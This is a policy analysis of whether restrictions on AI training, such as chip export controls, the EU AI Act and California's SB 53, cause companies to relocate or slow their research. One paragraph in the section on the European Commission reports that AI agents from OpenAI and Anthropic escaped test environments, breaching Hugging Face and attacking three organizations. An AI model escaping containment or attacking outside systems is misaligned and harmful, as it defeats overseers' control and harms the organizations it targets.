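A company that wanted to train abroad might not have to move its existing chips. By Stanford HAI's figures, world AI computing capacity grew from about 6.9 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 to 17.1 million a year later, so about 60 percent of it was less than a year old. If growth continued at anything like that pace, a company could leave its existing chips in place and send the next two years' orders to another country. Its American data centers would therefore keep it in the United States for less time than one would expect from their cost.

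The new chips would need data centers and electricity. A data center can be running in two to three years, according to IEA's *Energy demand from AI*, but power plants and transmission lines usually take longer. IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) lists gas turbines, transformers, grid connections, memory chips and chip packaging among the current bottlenecks. Many of these come from suppliers that serve the whole world, so a company that moved to another country would often still have to wait for the same suppliers.

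Electricity use is less concentrated than computing capacity. The IEA's growth projections imply that the United States used about 45 percent of the electricity consumed by the world's data centers in 2024, and China about 25 percent. These figures include data centers that do no AI work. They suggest that China's main handicap is chips rather than power.

A shortage of electricity could also push training abroad, even without a limit on research. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) reports that in 2025 Anthropic told the White House that American developers "may be forced to relocate overseas" if the country failed to meet AI's energy needs. Anthropic was asking the government for help with energy, so it had a reason to stress the danger. But if it was right, some training would leave anyway, and an estimate of the leakage rate would have to subtract that training.

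The nearest stem cell counterpart to a data center is the monkey colony in Kunming, which was far harder to duplicate than an incubator.

The United States also has some control over the supply of AI chips abroad, whereas it could not have stopped Swedish or Israeli biologists from deriving their own embryonic stem cells. Nvidia's chips supply more than 60 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, and Google and Amazon account for much of the rest. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all the leading chips. The United States already restricts chip exports to China, so it could in principle combine a limit on training at home with limits on supplying chips to sites abroad.

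China would find it hard to use its own chips to do the AI training now done in the United States. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps about 1 percent by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips. Wholesale relocation to China is therefore unlikely, but this doesn't rule out Mike Johnson's worry that China could overtake a paused United States by continuing its own work.

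### Trained models and customers

Stanford HAI counted 50 notable new models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China and five from South Korea. Canada, France, Britain and Hong Kong had one each. According to Dror Poleg's *Data Dashboard*, the United States and China account for nearly the whole frontier when models are weighted by training compute.

A trained model is a set of numbers, called weights, stored in files. Someone who has the files can copy them to another continent in hours. Developers can share them the way laboratories share a stem cell line, except that cells must travel frozen and need skilled people to keep them alive.

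Developers often keep their models' weights to themselves. Of 95 notable models in 2025, 45 were available through an API, which lets customers send requests to a model running on the developer's or a cloud company's computers. The stem cell equivalent would be Harvard running other scientists' experiments for them without shipping the cells. Many other developers published their weights, and a country can't recall those copies by restricting the work later. If a country stopped new training, researchers everywhere could still study and adapt the published models, just as American biologists went on using H1 and H9. But having a copy of a model doesn't give anyone the chips or skills to train its successor.

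Customers are the one input that does not move. Revenue is the best available clue to how the market is divided between countries. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10 percent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. This comparison counts revenue by where the seller is based, and American companies have many foreign customers, so it overstates the American share of the market.

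Stem cell research had no comparable customers. University laboratories sold almost nothing, so a government could not influence a laboratory in Singapore by threatening to block its products. With AI companies, that threat can be more effective than any rule about where the research takes place.

### Four ways to move

An AI company can move its legal seat, research staff, training runs or product releases without moving the others. The times below are rough guesses.

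| What moves | What changes | Time needed | Does research leave? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal seat | Where the company is registered | Months | No |
| Research staff | Where people work | Months to a few years | Yes |
| Training runs | Where the computers are | Weeks if rented, years if newly built | Partly |
| Product release | Where customers can use the model | Days | No |

A company that changes its legal seat escapes only the rules that depend on where it is registered. A company that withholds a product from a country may deprive people there of something useful, but it does not move its researchers. Neither counts toward F, the research that other countries gain.

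Training runs are harder to classify. If a team in California rents computers in Malaysia, the ideas and most of the expertise stay in California, while the electricity use and the construction jobs go to Malaysia. John Zhang divided his work in a similar way when he created an embryo in New York and sent it to Mexico. The usual statistics would not show the move, because the database behind Stanford HAI's count assigns a model to the countries where its authors' institutions are based. Anyone measuring leakage would also need to know where the computers were.

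A company also doesn't necessarily escape the law by moving its computers abroad. A government could forbid people on its territory to direct a large training run in any country, much as German law covers scientists who help derive embryonic stem cells abroad. The company would then have to move its staff too, which is slower and more expensive.

### When moving pays

A company has a financial reason to move if the compliance costs it would save each year exceed the yearly cost of moving plus the yearly value of the markets and inputs it would lose:

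C(home) − C(away) > M + V

C is the yearly cost of complying with the rules in each place. M is the cost of moving, spread over the years the company expects to benefit, and V is the value of what it loses by leaving.

Suppose complying with a rule costs a company 50 a year at home and 10 abroad. Moving costs 100 once, or 20 a year spread over five years, and the company would lose another 10 a year by being farther from suppliers and skilled staff. Moving would therefore save 40 a year in compliance costs and add 30 a year in other costs, so the company moves.

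| Situation | C(home) | C(away) | Saving | M + V | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule covers work done at home | 50 | 10 | 40 | 30 | Moves |
| Rule covers everything sold at home | 50 | 45 | 5 | 30 | Stays |
| Same rule, but the company gives up home customers worth 100 a year | 50 | 10 | 40 | 130 | Stays |
| Rule covers work done at home, but the company expects it to last only two years | 50 | 10 | 40 | 60 | Stays |

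In the second row, the company still has to comply after moving because it sells to the same customers. It saves 5 only because the rule doesn't cover some of its work, such as models it never sells at home. In the third row, the company escapes the rule by abandoning the home market, which is worthwhile only if that market is small. A threat to close the market would therefore be stronger coming from the United States or the European Union than from a small country.

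The last row matters for rules that look temporary. A company that expects the next government to repeal a rule has fewer years to recover the cost of moving, so it may prefer to wait.

Access to a market keeps a company in place only if it can keep that access by complying, and a complete ban removes that option. Suppose the company earns 100 a year from home customers and 150 from foreign ones, and the home government bans developing or selling its models. The company loses the home customers whether it moves or not. Moving would recover the 150 from abroad, less 10 for compliance there, and 140 is far more than 30. To keep the company from leaving, the government would have to rely on other obstacles, such as the company's need for chips or its employees' reluctance to emigrate.

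Under the 2001 limit on stem cell funding, a biologist with another sponsor mainly needed to raise the money and equip a second laboratory to continue the work at home. This was usually easier than moving to Singapore.

### Rules on products and rules on research

A *market-access rule* applies to whatever is sold or used in a territory, wherever it was made. The European Union's AI Act is mainly of this kind. It applies to companies that put AI systems or general-purpose models on the European market, wherever the companies are based. It also covers foreign providers if people in the Union use what their systems produce.

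Such a rule can influence research on another continent. The act requires companies that sell general-purpose models in Europe to have a policy for respecting European copyright law. Its preamble says this holds wherever the training took place, so a company can't avoid the duty by training in a country with looser copyright rules. Germany's Stem Cell Act similarly covers cells used in Germany even if they were derived in Israel.

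The act probably still leaves some gaps. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025), a study of how companies might get around it, argues that companies can still benefit from moving themselves or their systems. A post on Völkerrechtsblog, an international law site, warns that companies could work in permissive countries and reach restrictive markets through intermediaries.

The larger gap is research that never becomes a product. The act exempts AI developed and used solely for scientific research, and it generally exempts research, testing and development done before a system or model goes on the market or into service. A company that releases a model has to document how it trained the model, so the rules eventually apply to the earlier work, but they may not if the company never releases it.

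If a company in California trains a powerful model and uses it only to help its own staff design the next one, it could plausibly argue that the act doesn't apply. The argument would be weaker in Paris, because the act counts a company's own use of an AI system in the EU as putting it into service. The preamble says that the riskiest general-purpose models should always be subject to the relevant duties, but it also excludes models still in research and development from the definition of a general-purpose model.

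This is a serious limitation if the aim is to slow frontier research. A model that speeds up a company's own research could matter a great deal even if no customer ever uses it. A rule on training would cover that model, but only within the country's borders, so it would give the company more reason to move. Combining the two kinds of rule would still not cover unreleased work done abroad.

### How companies and regulators respond to each other

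The formula treats the rules as fixed, but a government can change them when companies start to leave. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold model this as a game played in turns. The government first decides whether to regulate. If it does, companies comply or try to evade the rules, for instance by operating from another country. The government then either tolerates this or steps up enforcement, perhaps by extending its law to foreign companies whose products affect its citizens. Companies can respond by leaving the market. In the example above, the cost abroad rises from 10 to 45 because the government extends its law.

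The game can end with no regulation, compliance, evasion by some companies, or withdrawal. Google and Meta withdrew from China rather than comply with its censorship laws. Chinese users lost the companies' products as a result, but the model barely covers where research goes.

Lancieri and colleagues then consider several governments regulating at once, which again gives four possible outcomes. Countries may keep different rules and tolerate some evasion. They may harmonize their rules. One large market may set the standard for everyone, which is known as the Brussels effect. For example, Apple switched its chargers to USB-C worldwide after the European Union required it. Or countries may insist on such different rules that companies have to build separate products or abandon some markets.

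They expect something close to the last outcome, with countries cooperating only where it clearly benefits them. They think a Brussels effect is unlikely soon, because governments treat AI as a matter of security and industrial policy. The full article, Lancieri's *AI regulation* (2025), adds that governments have to weigh the risk of companies seeking out looser rules against the drawbacks of fragmented rules, and that this tradeoff may lead like-minded countries to form clubs.

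The model helps identify who might respond to whom, but it doesn't estimate any of the costs, so it can't show how often companies would move. Lancieri and colleagues suggest that loose American rules may encourage companies to shift operations to the United States. However, 72 percent of the computing capacity is already there, so most of the industry doesn't need to move.

### One model for every market

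If companies can't build a separate model for each place, even a small jurisdiction might set rules for everyone. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, makes this argument about American states in The Regulatory Review's *Extraterritorial Limits on States as Laboratories of AI Policy*. Training a frontier model takes months, and a company can't train one version for New York and another for Texas. A New York law that changes how the company trains its models therefore changes the model Texans use. Frazier considers this a constitutional problem, because Texans had no vote on the law.

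If New York's rule covers any developer that offers its model in the state, moving the laboratory to Texas saves a company almost nothing. To escape the rule, it would have to stop serving New York, and few companies would give up that market to avoid a moderate compliance cost.

Frazier's argument is strongest for rules about training, such as what data a company may use or which tests it must run before continuing. It is weaker for rules about how a model behaves, because a company can train a model once and then adjust it for different places by adding filters or giving it different instructions. Lancieri and colleagues expect companies to build products for particular jurisdictions, and these adjustments would let them do that without paying for a second training run.

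The argument also depends on the state regulating what companies offer to its residents. If New York only banned large training runs within its borders, companies could train the same model in New Jersey and still sell it to New Yorkers.

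## What restrictions on AI have moved or slowed so far

No government seems to have banned large training runs within its borders yet, so there is no direct test of the relocation claim. But several governments have restricted other parts of AI work. Italy blocked a chatbot, the European Union and California imposed duties on developers, the United States cut off China's supply of the best chips, and China stopped an American company from buying a start-up with Chinese roots.

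### Italy's block on ChatGPT

On April 1, 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT. It saw no legal basis for OpenAI's mass collection of personal data to train the model. It lifted the block about four weeks later, after OpenAI had responded to its concerns. The block covered only the use of ChatGPT, so Italian researchers could keep building models, and programmers could still use GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that ran on OpenAI's technology.

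Because the block came suddenly, economists could use it to study what happens when people lose access to an AI tool. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, used difference-in-differences to compare 1,786 users in Italy with 6,407 in Austria and France on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. Their preferred measure was whether a user published a release, a finished version of a program that others can install.

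On the first two working days of the block, Italian users who listed an employer or other organization became about 50 percent less likely to publish a release. Over the next three working days, the block had no significant effect.

The 50 percent figure is uncertain, since the published standard error implies a range from about 9 to 91 percent. Only about 2.4 percent of these users published a release on a given day, so the whole effect amounts to roughly 23 missing releases. Broader measures of coding activity did not fall significantly, and users who listed no organization showed no effect.

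Kreitmeir and Raschky also looked for signs that Italians were getting around the block. The simplest way was a virtual private network (VPN), which can make a computer appear to be in another country. On the first working day, Google searches about VPNs were 52 points higher than expected on an index that runs to 100, and over the week they averaged 21 points higher. Use of Tor bridges, hard-to-detect entry points to a network that hides a user's location, rose by about 9 percent, while ordinary Tor connections hardly changed.

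They concluded that programmers lost two days finding a way around the block and then went back to work. This is plausible, but the search and Tor figures cover everyone in Italy, so we can't tell from them whether the programmers who stopped publishing releases were the ones looking for VPNs.

A year later, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) replaced the paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, which reached a different conclusion. It covered more than 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison and used broader measures of output. They found no significant effect on the output of Italian users as a whole. Less experienced users became about 10 percent more likely to produce something in the first two working days of the ban, perhaps because ChatGPT had been giving them faulty code that took time to fix. The only clear loss was that Italian users became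 about a third less likely to close an issue (a reported bug or request) on a given day.

Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, followed 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before Italy's four-week block of ChatGPT until four weeks after it. They estimate that losing ChatGPT reduced coding activity by 6.4 percent and the use of new programming languages by 8.4 percent. Software takes weeks to write and test, so a study of the first few days could easily miss a loss of this size. They also checked whether VPNs or rival chatbots had distorted the result and concluded that they made little difference.

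If the 6.4 percent figure is right, many programmers didn't get around the block and worked a little more slowly. None of the three papers has evidence on whether AI research moved, because the block didn't restrict any. The block is also a poor guide to how easily a developer could evade a limit on training, because training requires chips, which a VPN doesn't supply.

### Late products in Europe

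Several AI products reached the European Union late, and critics of the AI Act often count these delays among its costs. The best-known cases had other causes:

- Google released its chatbot Bard in the EU in July 2023, almost four months after the United States and Britain, because Ireland's privacy regulator had questions about it.
- Apple held back its new AI features for European iPhones in 2024 and blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law. It released them in April 2025.
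- Meta said in July 2024 that it would not offer its next Llama models that could interpret images in the EU. Its main complaint was about how privacy law applied to training data.

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models did not apply until August 2025. Companies may have held back some products in anticipation, but these three cases are better evidence about privacy and competition law than about the Act. In these cases, large developers that disliked a market-access rule withheld a product from Europeans for a while but kept developing it, so this delayed customers' access more than it delayed research.

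It is harder to tell whether the act has reduced European research or driven out start-ups. In a 2022 survey by appliedAI, a German organization that promotes the use of AI, 16 percent of European AI start-ups said they were considering giving up AI development or leaving the EU. They were describing intentions, and the act was still a draft. When American stem cell scientists gave similar answers, no exodus followed.

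Nobody seems to have published a convincing estimate of how many start-ups followed through. Comparing investment in Europe and the United States wouldn't answer the question, because Europe was far behind before the act existed and American investment has since soared for reasons unrelated to European law. There is also no obvious comparison field, as RNA interference was for stem cells, because the act applies to almost every kind of AI.

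The clearest response from European companies has been lobbying. In July 2025, 45 of the largest signed a letter asking the European Commission to pause the act's strictest requirements for two years, according to *Regulatory Tipping Point* (Fischer, 2026). Critics complained about unclear guidance, missing technical standards and compliance costs, which weigh most on small companies. The French developer Mistral signed the letter. Two months later it raised €1.7 billion in a round led by the Dutch company ASML, and it stayed in Paris.

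The lobbying had some success. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring and credit scoring, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. It kept the main dates for general-purpose models. The prospect of a postponement may have helped keep some companies in Europe. It also makes the act's effect harder to measure, because companies were responding to a law they expected to change.

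### The Commission's questions to Anthropic and OpenAI

On August 2, 2026, the European Commission gained the power to demand evaluations of general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3 percent of global revenue (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). By late August, it had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*).

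In October the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions about AI agents that had escaped from test environments over the summer. OpenAI's models had breached Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's Claude had attacked three organizations. Both companies replied. The Commission is now preparing formal investigations that could open in December or January, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was still assessing the replies.

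The companies could argue in their defense that the agents escaped during tests and that the act exempts research. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the escapes could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that some lawyers dispute that the act covers this.

If the Commission's reading prevails, a developer that sells models in Europe will be accountable under the act for tests it runs in California, or in Singapore if it moves them there. If the lawyers are right, the act gives companies little reason to slow unreleased research or to move it.

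### California's predicted exodus

In 2024 California state senator Scott Wiener proposed SB 1047, a safety law for frontier AI. It would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 (a hundred trillion trillion) operations in training. The second condition is a *compute threshold*, a legal trigger based on the amount of calculation used in training. Developers of these models would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut the models down, and hire an outside auditor every year. The state could have sued them over catastrophic harm.

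Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote to Wiener that the bill would slow innovation and lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave California. Wiener replied that leaving would be pointless because the bill covered any company that did business in the state, wherever it was based. If Wiener was right, the bill set a condition for access to the largest state market in the country.

Opponents also argued that founders might avoid a state whose politicians seemed hostile, or start their companies elsewhere in case stricter laws followed. This argument doesn't depend on where a company is based, so it is a more plausible explanation of how a market-access rule could cause relocation. But the effect would also be harder to detect, because a company that never opened in California doesn't appear in any list of departures.

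Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, so it is unknown whether companies would have left California because of it. He objected that it singled out the largest models even though smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also pointed out that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California. The threat of an exodus may have influenced his decision without any company having to move.

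A year later Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations and places most of its duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, who must publish their safety frameworks. Developers must also report serious incidents, usually within 15 days, and may not punish employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risks. The law dropped the shutdown requirement, the audits and the new liability for catastrophes. Anthropic endorsed it before it passed.

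The main developers have not left California. OpenAI and Anthropic are still in San Francisco, and Google and Meta are still in Silicon Valley. Most American AI investment in 2025 went to California, although investors knew from September that the law was coming.

A count of companies that moved while an AI bill was pending could easily mislead, because some may have moved for other reasons. In July 2024, while the legislature was debating SB 1047, Elon Musk, who runs the AI developer xAI, announced that he would move the headquarters of SpaceX and the social network X to Texas. He blamed a state law about schools and students' gender identity, and the following month he came out in favor of SB 1047.

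Much of the computing had also gone outside California before SB 53 took effect. xAI built its main data center in Memphis, Tennessee, and OpenAI's best-known new site is in Abilene, Texas. Electricity and land are expensive in California, which explains these choices better than SB 53 does, because the law applies wherever the training takes place. Anyone who counted data centers after 2026 would find a lot of growth outside the state and could wrongly attribute it to SB 53.

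The record so far counts against the prediction that developers would leave over any safety law. But SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, and we can infer much less about SB 1047, which would have cost developers more. There is also little evidence of slowing, because developers can comply with SB 53 without waiting for anyone's permission to train or release a model.

Companies could also try to get the state's law overridden, which would cost less than moving. Some supported a proposal in Congress to bar states from regulating AI for ten years. Fischer describes it as a moratorium the federal government briefly considered and then rejected. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove it from a budget bill.

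### American chip controls and the missing computing power

In October 2022 the United States began requiring a license to export the most powerful AI chips to China. Nvidia then designed slightly weaker chips that were still legal to sell there, and a year later the government restricted those too. In April 2025 the Trump administration restricted another chip that Nvidia had made for the Chinese market, then allowed its sale again a few months later. In December 2025 the administration said it would allow sales of some more powerful chips.

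Unlike the rules in the other cases, these controls were meant to reduce research in a country other than the one that wrote them. Here D is the AI work lost in China, and F is the work done elsewhere instead.

By a rough estimate, the export controls may have left China with about half the AI computing capacity it would otherwise have had. Nvidia told investors in November 2023 that China and other restricted destinations had been providing 20 to 25 percent of its data center revenue. The same share of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, which was about 17.1 million H100-equivalents, would be 3.4 to 4.3 million. Epoch AI estimated that smugglers had supplied 660,000, or about a third of China's capacity, which implies that China had about 2 million in total.

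This is probably too high. Chinese companies were buying extra chips before the rules tightened, which inflated their share of Nvidia's revenue. American companies have also increased their spending enormously since 2023, so China's share would probably have fallen even without any controls.

By the same arithmetic, China would have had only about 1.3 million H100-equivalents without smuggling. Smuggled chips therefore offset between a fifth and a third of the shortfall the controls would otherwise have caused. This weakened the controls considerably, but most of the shortfall remained. The smuggled chips also let the work stay in China, so they don't count toward F.

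The American rules mainly control where chips go, so a Chinese company can rent them in another country without importing any. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were among the companies training their newest models in Southeast Asian data centers, and that this had become more common after the restrictions imposed that April. This is the best evidence that a restriction on AI has moved frontier training across a border, although the engineers could stay in China. No reliable public figure exists for how much capacity Chinese companies rent.

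Chinese developers also changed how they worked. DeepSeek trained the model behind its late-2024 breakthrough on 2,048 of the weaker Nvidia chips, using unusually efficient methods. Such methods save money for everyone, so DeepSeek had a reason to develop them even without the controls, and a company that uses its chips well would usually still prefer to have many more. Both points weaken the claim, made by some people, that the controls backfired by forcing Chinese engineers to innovate.

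### Whether the controls slowed Chinese models

People who think the controls failed can point to the narrowing gap between Chinese and American models, which one might have expected to widen if the controls were holding China back. Stanford HAI's 2025 index measured the gap with ratings from a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models. The best American model led the best Chinese one by 9.3 percent in January 2024 and by 1.7 percent in February 2025.

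People who think the controls slowed China reply that it might have caught up completely without them. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the chip restrictions and had never been money. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had delayed a new model after failing to train it on Huawei's chips. Liang had an interest in looser controls, but a developer with plenty of computing power would have had little reason to try training on unfamiliar hardware.

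Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by seven months on average since 2023, and the best Chinese models are still some months behind. This lag is consistent with China's shortage of chips. World AI computing capacity grew about 2.5-fold in 2025, and at that pace, halving a country's capacity would set it back about nine months.

The match could easily be a coincidence. China was already behind in 2022, and a developer that lacks computing power can still catch up on capability by studying published models and papers. The controls also took time to have an effect, because companies could keep training on chips they had bought before the rules tightened. The controls have almost certainly reduced China's computing power and probably slowed the development of its best models somewhat, but nobody has isolated how many months of the lag they caused.

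### Manus leaves China

Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents, moved its legal seat and much of its staff within a few months. The Chinese entrepreneur Xiao Hong founded it in 2022, and in spring 2025 it raised $75 million from the American venture capital firm Benchmark, although American rules limit investment in Chinese AI companies. According to China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026), Manus then closed its Chinese offices, laid off employees and moved to Singapore, where its parent company reincorporated to get around the American limits.

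Caixin's *China Orders Reversal of Meta’s $2 Billion Manus Deal* (2026) dates Manus's move out of China to July 2025. The Chinese company left so that it could keep its existing sponsor despite a restriction on American money. When stem cell funding was restricted, American biologists had instead looked for new sponsors so that they could stay in the country.

In December 2025 Meta announced it was buying Manus for about $2 billion. Meta said that most of the start-up's employees were in Singapore and that no Chinese ownership would remain. In January China's commerce ministry said it would check whether the sale complied with rules on technology exports and outbound investment. In March officials called Xiao and his chief scientist, Ji Yichao, to Beijing and then barred them from leaving the country, according to Reuters reporting cited by Quartz (2026). Their former employees kept working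 at Meta's office in Singapore.

On April 27, 2026, China's main planning agency prohibited Meta's acquisition of the AI startup Manus and told the parties to withdraw. Its one-sentence decision gave no reasons, the Associated Press reports in *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026). Meta had already completed the purchase but began to unwind it. From the beginning of June, Meta barred Manus and its staff from Meta's internal data systems, according to The Business Times' *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (2026).

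Manus announced in August that it would become independent again. In October its parent company raised more than $500 million from Boyu Capital, IDG Capital and earlier backers including Tencent, according to AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026; the headline figure is in Singapore dollars). *Manus returns to China's AI agent race with US$500 million reset* (Yu, 2026) describes the attempt to find opportunities outside China as a failure.

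Manus moved to Singapore about three months after an American investment, which shows how quickly an AI company can relocate. An established stem cell laboratory was hard to move at all. But the case also supports the view that governments can prevent relocation, because registering in Singapore did not put Manus beyond Beijing's reach. Beijing could still stop the founders at the border, and lawyers whose views Caixin summarized suggested that moving the code to Singapore might have fallen under Chinese export rules.

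This case is limited evidence for either side. Beijing reversed the change of owner, but some of the work may well have stayed in Singapore. Manus also didn't have its own foundation model (a large general-purpose model on which others can build products), so its move is little evidence of how easily a company could relocate frontier training.

The order may have had more effect on other companies. Some founders had hoped that a base in Singapore would let them avoid interference from both governments, a strategy that Entrepreneur's *Meta Thought It Had a $2 Billion Deal for AI Startup Manus* calls "Singapore-washing." *China Nixes Meta-Manus Tie-Up* reports a chilling effect on founders and investors who had counted on this strategy. That is believable, since few founders would want to risk being unable to leave the country, but nobody has counted how many companies decided not to move.

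### China's draft export controls

In October 2026 the Chinese government proposed adding 40 technologies to its export controls, 23 of them in AI. Of the 40, the draft list would prohibit the export of 14 and restrict the other 26, which companies could still export if they followed the rules. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times, says the prohibitions would cover agents that serve national defense or core government work, and the core technology of large models trained on the country's key sensitive data.

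China's proposed controls on AI exports would apply when a company deploys a model containing restricted technology overseas, but not when foreigners use the model through an API, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). A Chinese developer could therefore serve customers in Brazil from computers in China without permission, but might need permission to install the same model in a Brazilian data center. Companies could still earn money abroad, but it would be harder for them to move the technology itself.

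Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) describes the proposed revision as routine and not aimed at any particular country. The revision is too recent to have had a measurable effect. A separate rule requiring advance registration took effect on October 16, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes Export Controls on 23 AI Technologies in Wider Draft* (2026).

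A country that limited frontier research at home could use controls like China's to make it harder for researchers to leave. But China's controls apply to developers who are free to continue their work there, so even if the controls succeed, they may not show that a country could keep researchers whose work it had banned.

### How the five cases compare

The best evidence for relocation is Chinese companies' AI training in Southeast Asia and Manus's move, because in both cases something valuable moved abroad soon after a restriction. China's chip shortage, which smuggling and rented computers have only partly relieved, is the best evidence for delay. Relocation and delay can happen together, since a company can move some of its training abroad and still have less computing power than it wants.

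In the five cases, no leading developer moved its research staff out of a country because of that country's rules. This is weaker evidence against relocation than it sounds, because none of the rules stopped a developer from doing frontier research at home.

The table sorts what happened in each case by the four possible results of a restriction.

| Case | Moved abroad | Continued at home | Changed form | Slowed or lost | Evidence |
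|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy's block on ChatGPT, 2023 | No research | Programmers kept working, and some probably evaded the block | Perhaps some use of other AI tools | No clear overall loss in the first week, but 6.4 percent less coding in a longer study | Good on programmers, none on research |
| EU AI Act | No measured effect | Mistral stayed and raised more money | No measured effect | Some products came late, mostly because of other laws | Weak |
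| California's SB 1047 and SB 53 | No major developer known to have left because of them | The main developers stayed | Developers must publish safety frameworks | No known delay | Weak, because SB 1047 never took effect and SB 53 is new |
| US chip controls | Some Chinese training, in Southeast Asia | Chinese developers used smuggled, weaker and domestic chips | More efficient training, perhaps partly because of the controls | Perhaps half of China's potential computing power, and probably some months of progress | Fair on chips, weak on the effect on models |
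| Manus and China's draft controls | Manus, to Singapore, before Beijing undid its sale | Manus found new investors after the sale collapsed | A possible shift toward API access if the draft takes effect | Perhaps other founders' plans to move | Good on Manus, none yet on the draft |

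## Whether proposed limits on AI could last

The British 14-day limit and the Dickey-Wicker rider have lasted for decades. Only a legislature could repeal them, and neither prevented much research that scientists were able to do. The limits that American lawmakers and AI companies proposed in the fall of 2026 will probably be harder to maintain, because several would restrict work that companies are already doing or expect to do soon.

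### The limits on offer

Some laws already set compute thresholds, which are limits on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, above which a developer takes on extra duties. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer then has to notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 and New York's similar RAISE Act set their thresholds at 10^26 operations. A company may cross any of these thresholds if it accepts the duties that follow.

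*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar unveiled in September, goes much further. It would permanently ban superintelligence, defined as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks," or that someone could easily modify to do so. The definition extends to AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written safety rules and a process for reviewing models.

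The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from two Democrats, Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them, even internally. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that the draft would also let a Commerce Department office require companies to set and obey limits on how fast capabilities grow or on the inputs to development. Those inputs would presumably include compute.

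On November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. The limits would loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved, but a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The measure that Altman and Brockman suggested was perplexity, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed a week earlier (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*).

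Under a perplexity limit, companies would agree not to train models that score below a certain perplexity. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and is roughly the number of equally likely next words the model is choosing between, so lower is better. To calculate it, a tester runs the model on text it was not trained on and records the probability p that it gave to each token (a word or piece of a word) that actually came next. The average of −ln p is the loss, and perplexity is e to the power of the loss. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8.

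One of the principles for legislation in Amodei's (2026) *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* would set a limit in days. Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

| Limit | Can an outsider check it? | Would it restrict feasible work at first? | Who could change it? |
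|---|---|---|---|
| Compute thresholds | Roughly, from the number of chips and the length of the run | No | The European Commission or a state legislature |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Not reliably | Yes | Congress, though the new agency's rules would end the pause |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Yes, for evaluators inside the company | Depends on the bounds | The regulator, under powers from Congress |
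| Perplexity limit | Only with access to the model and its training | Depends on the first limit | The companies |
| Waiting period | Yes, with access to company records | Yes, for a few weeks or months | Anthropic now, Congress if it became law |

### What an outsider could count

Compute is the easiest of these to estimate from outside. An Nvidia H100 chip running at a realistic 40 percent of its top speed does about 4 × 10^14 operations a second, so a developer would need about 29,000 of them for 100 days to reach 10^26 operations. An inspector who knew how many chips a company had used, and for how long, could tell whether it was near the threshold.

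The 14-day limit corresponds to about the same stage of human embryo development in 2026 as it did in 1990, but a compute threshold doesn't correspond to a fixed level of AI capability. Developers keep finding ways to train better models with the same number of operations, so models trained with just under 10^26 operations become more capable every year. Legislators would have to lower the threshold to keep covering models of a given ability. Chips are also becoming cheaper, so more companies will reach the threshold and have a reason to ask for a higher one.

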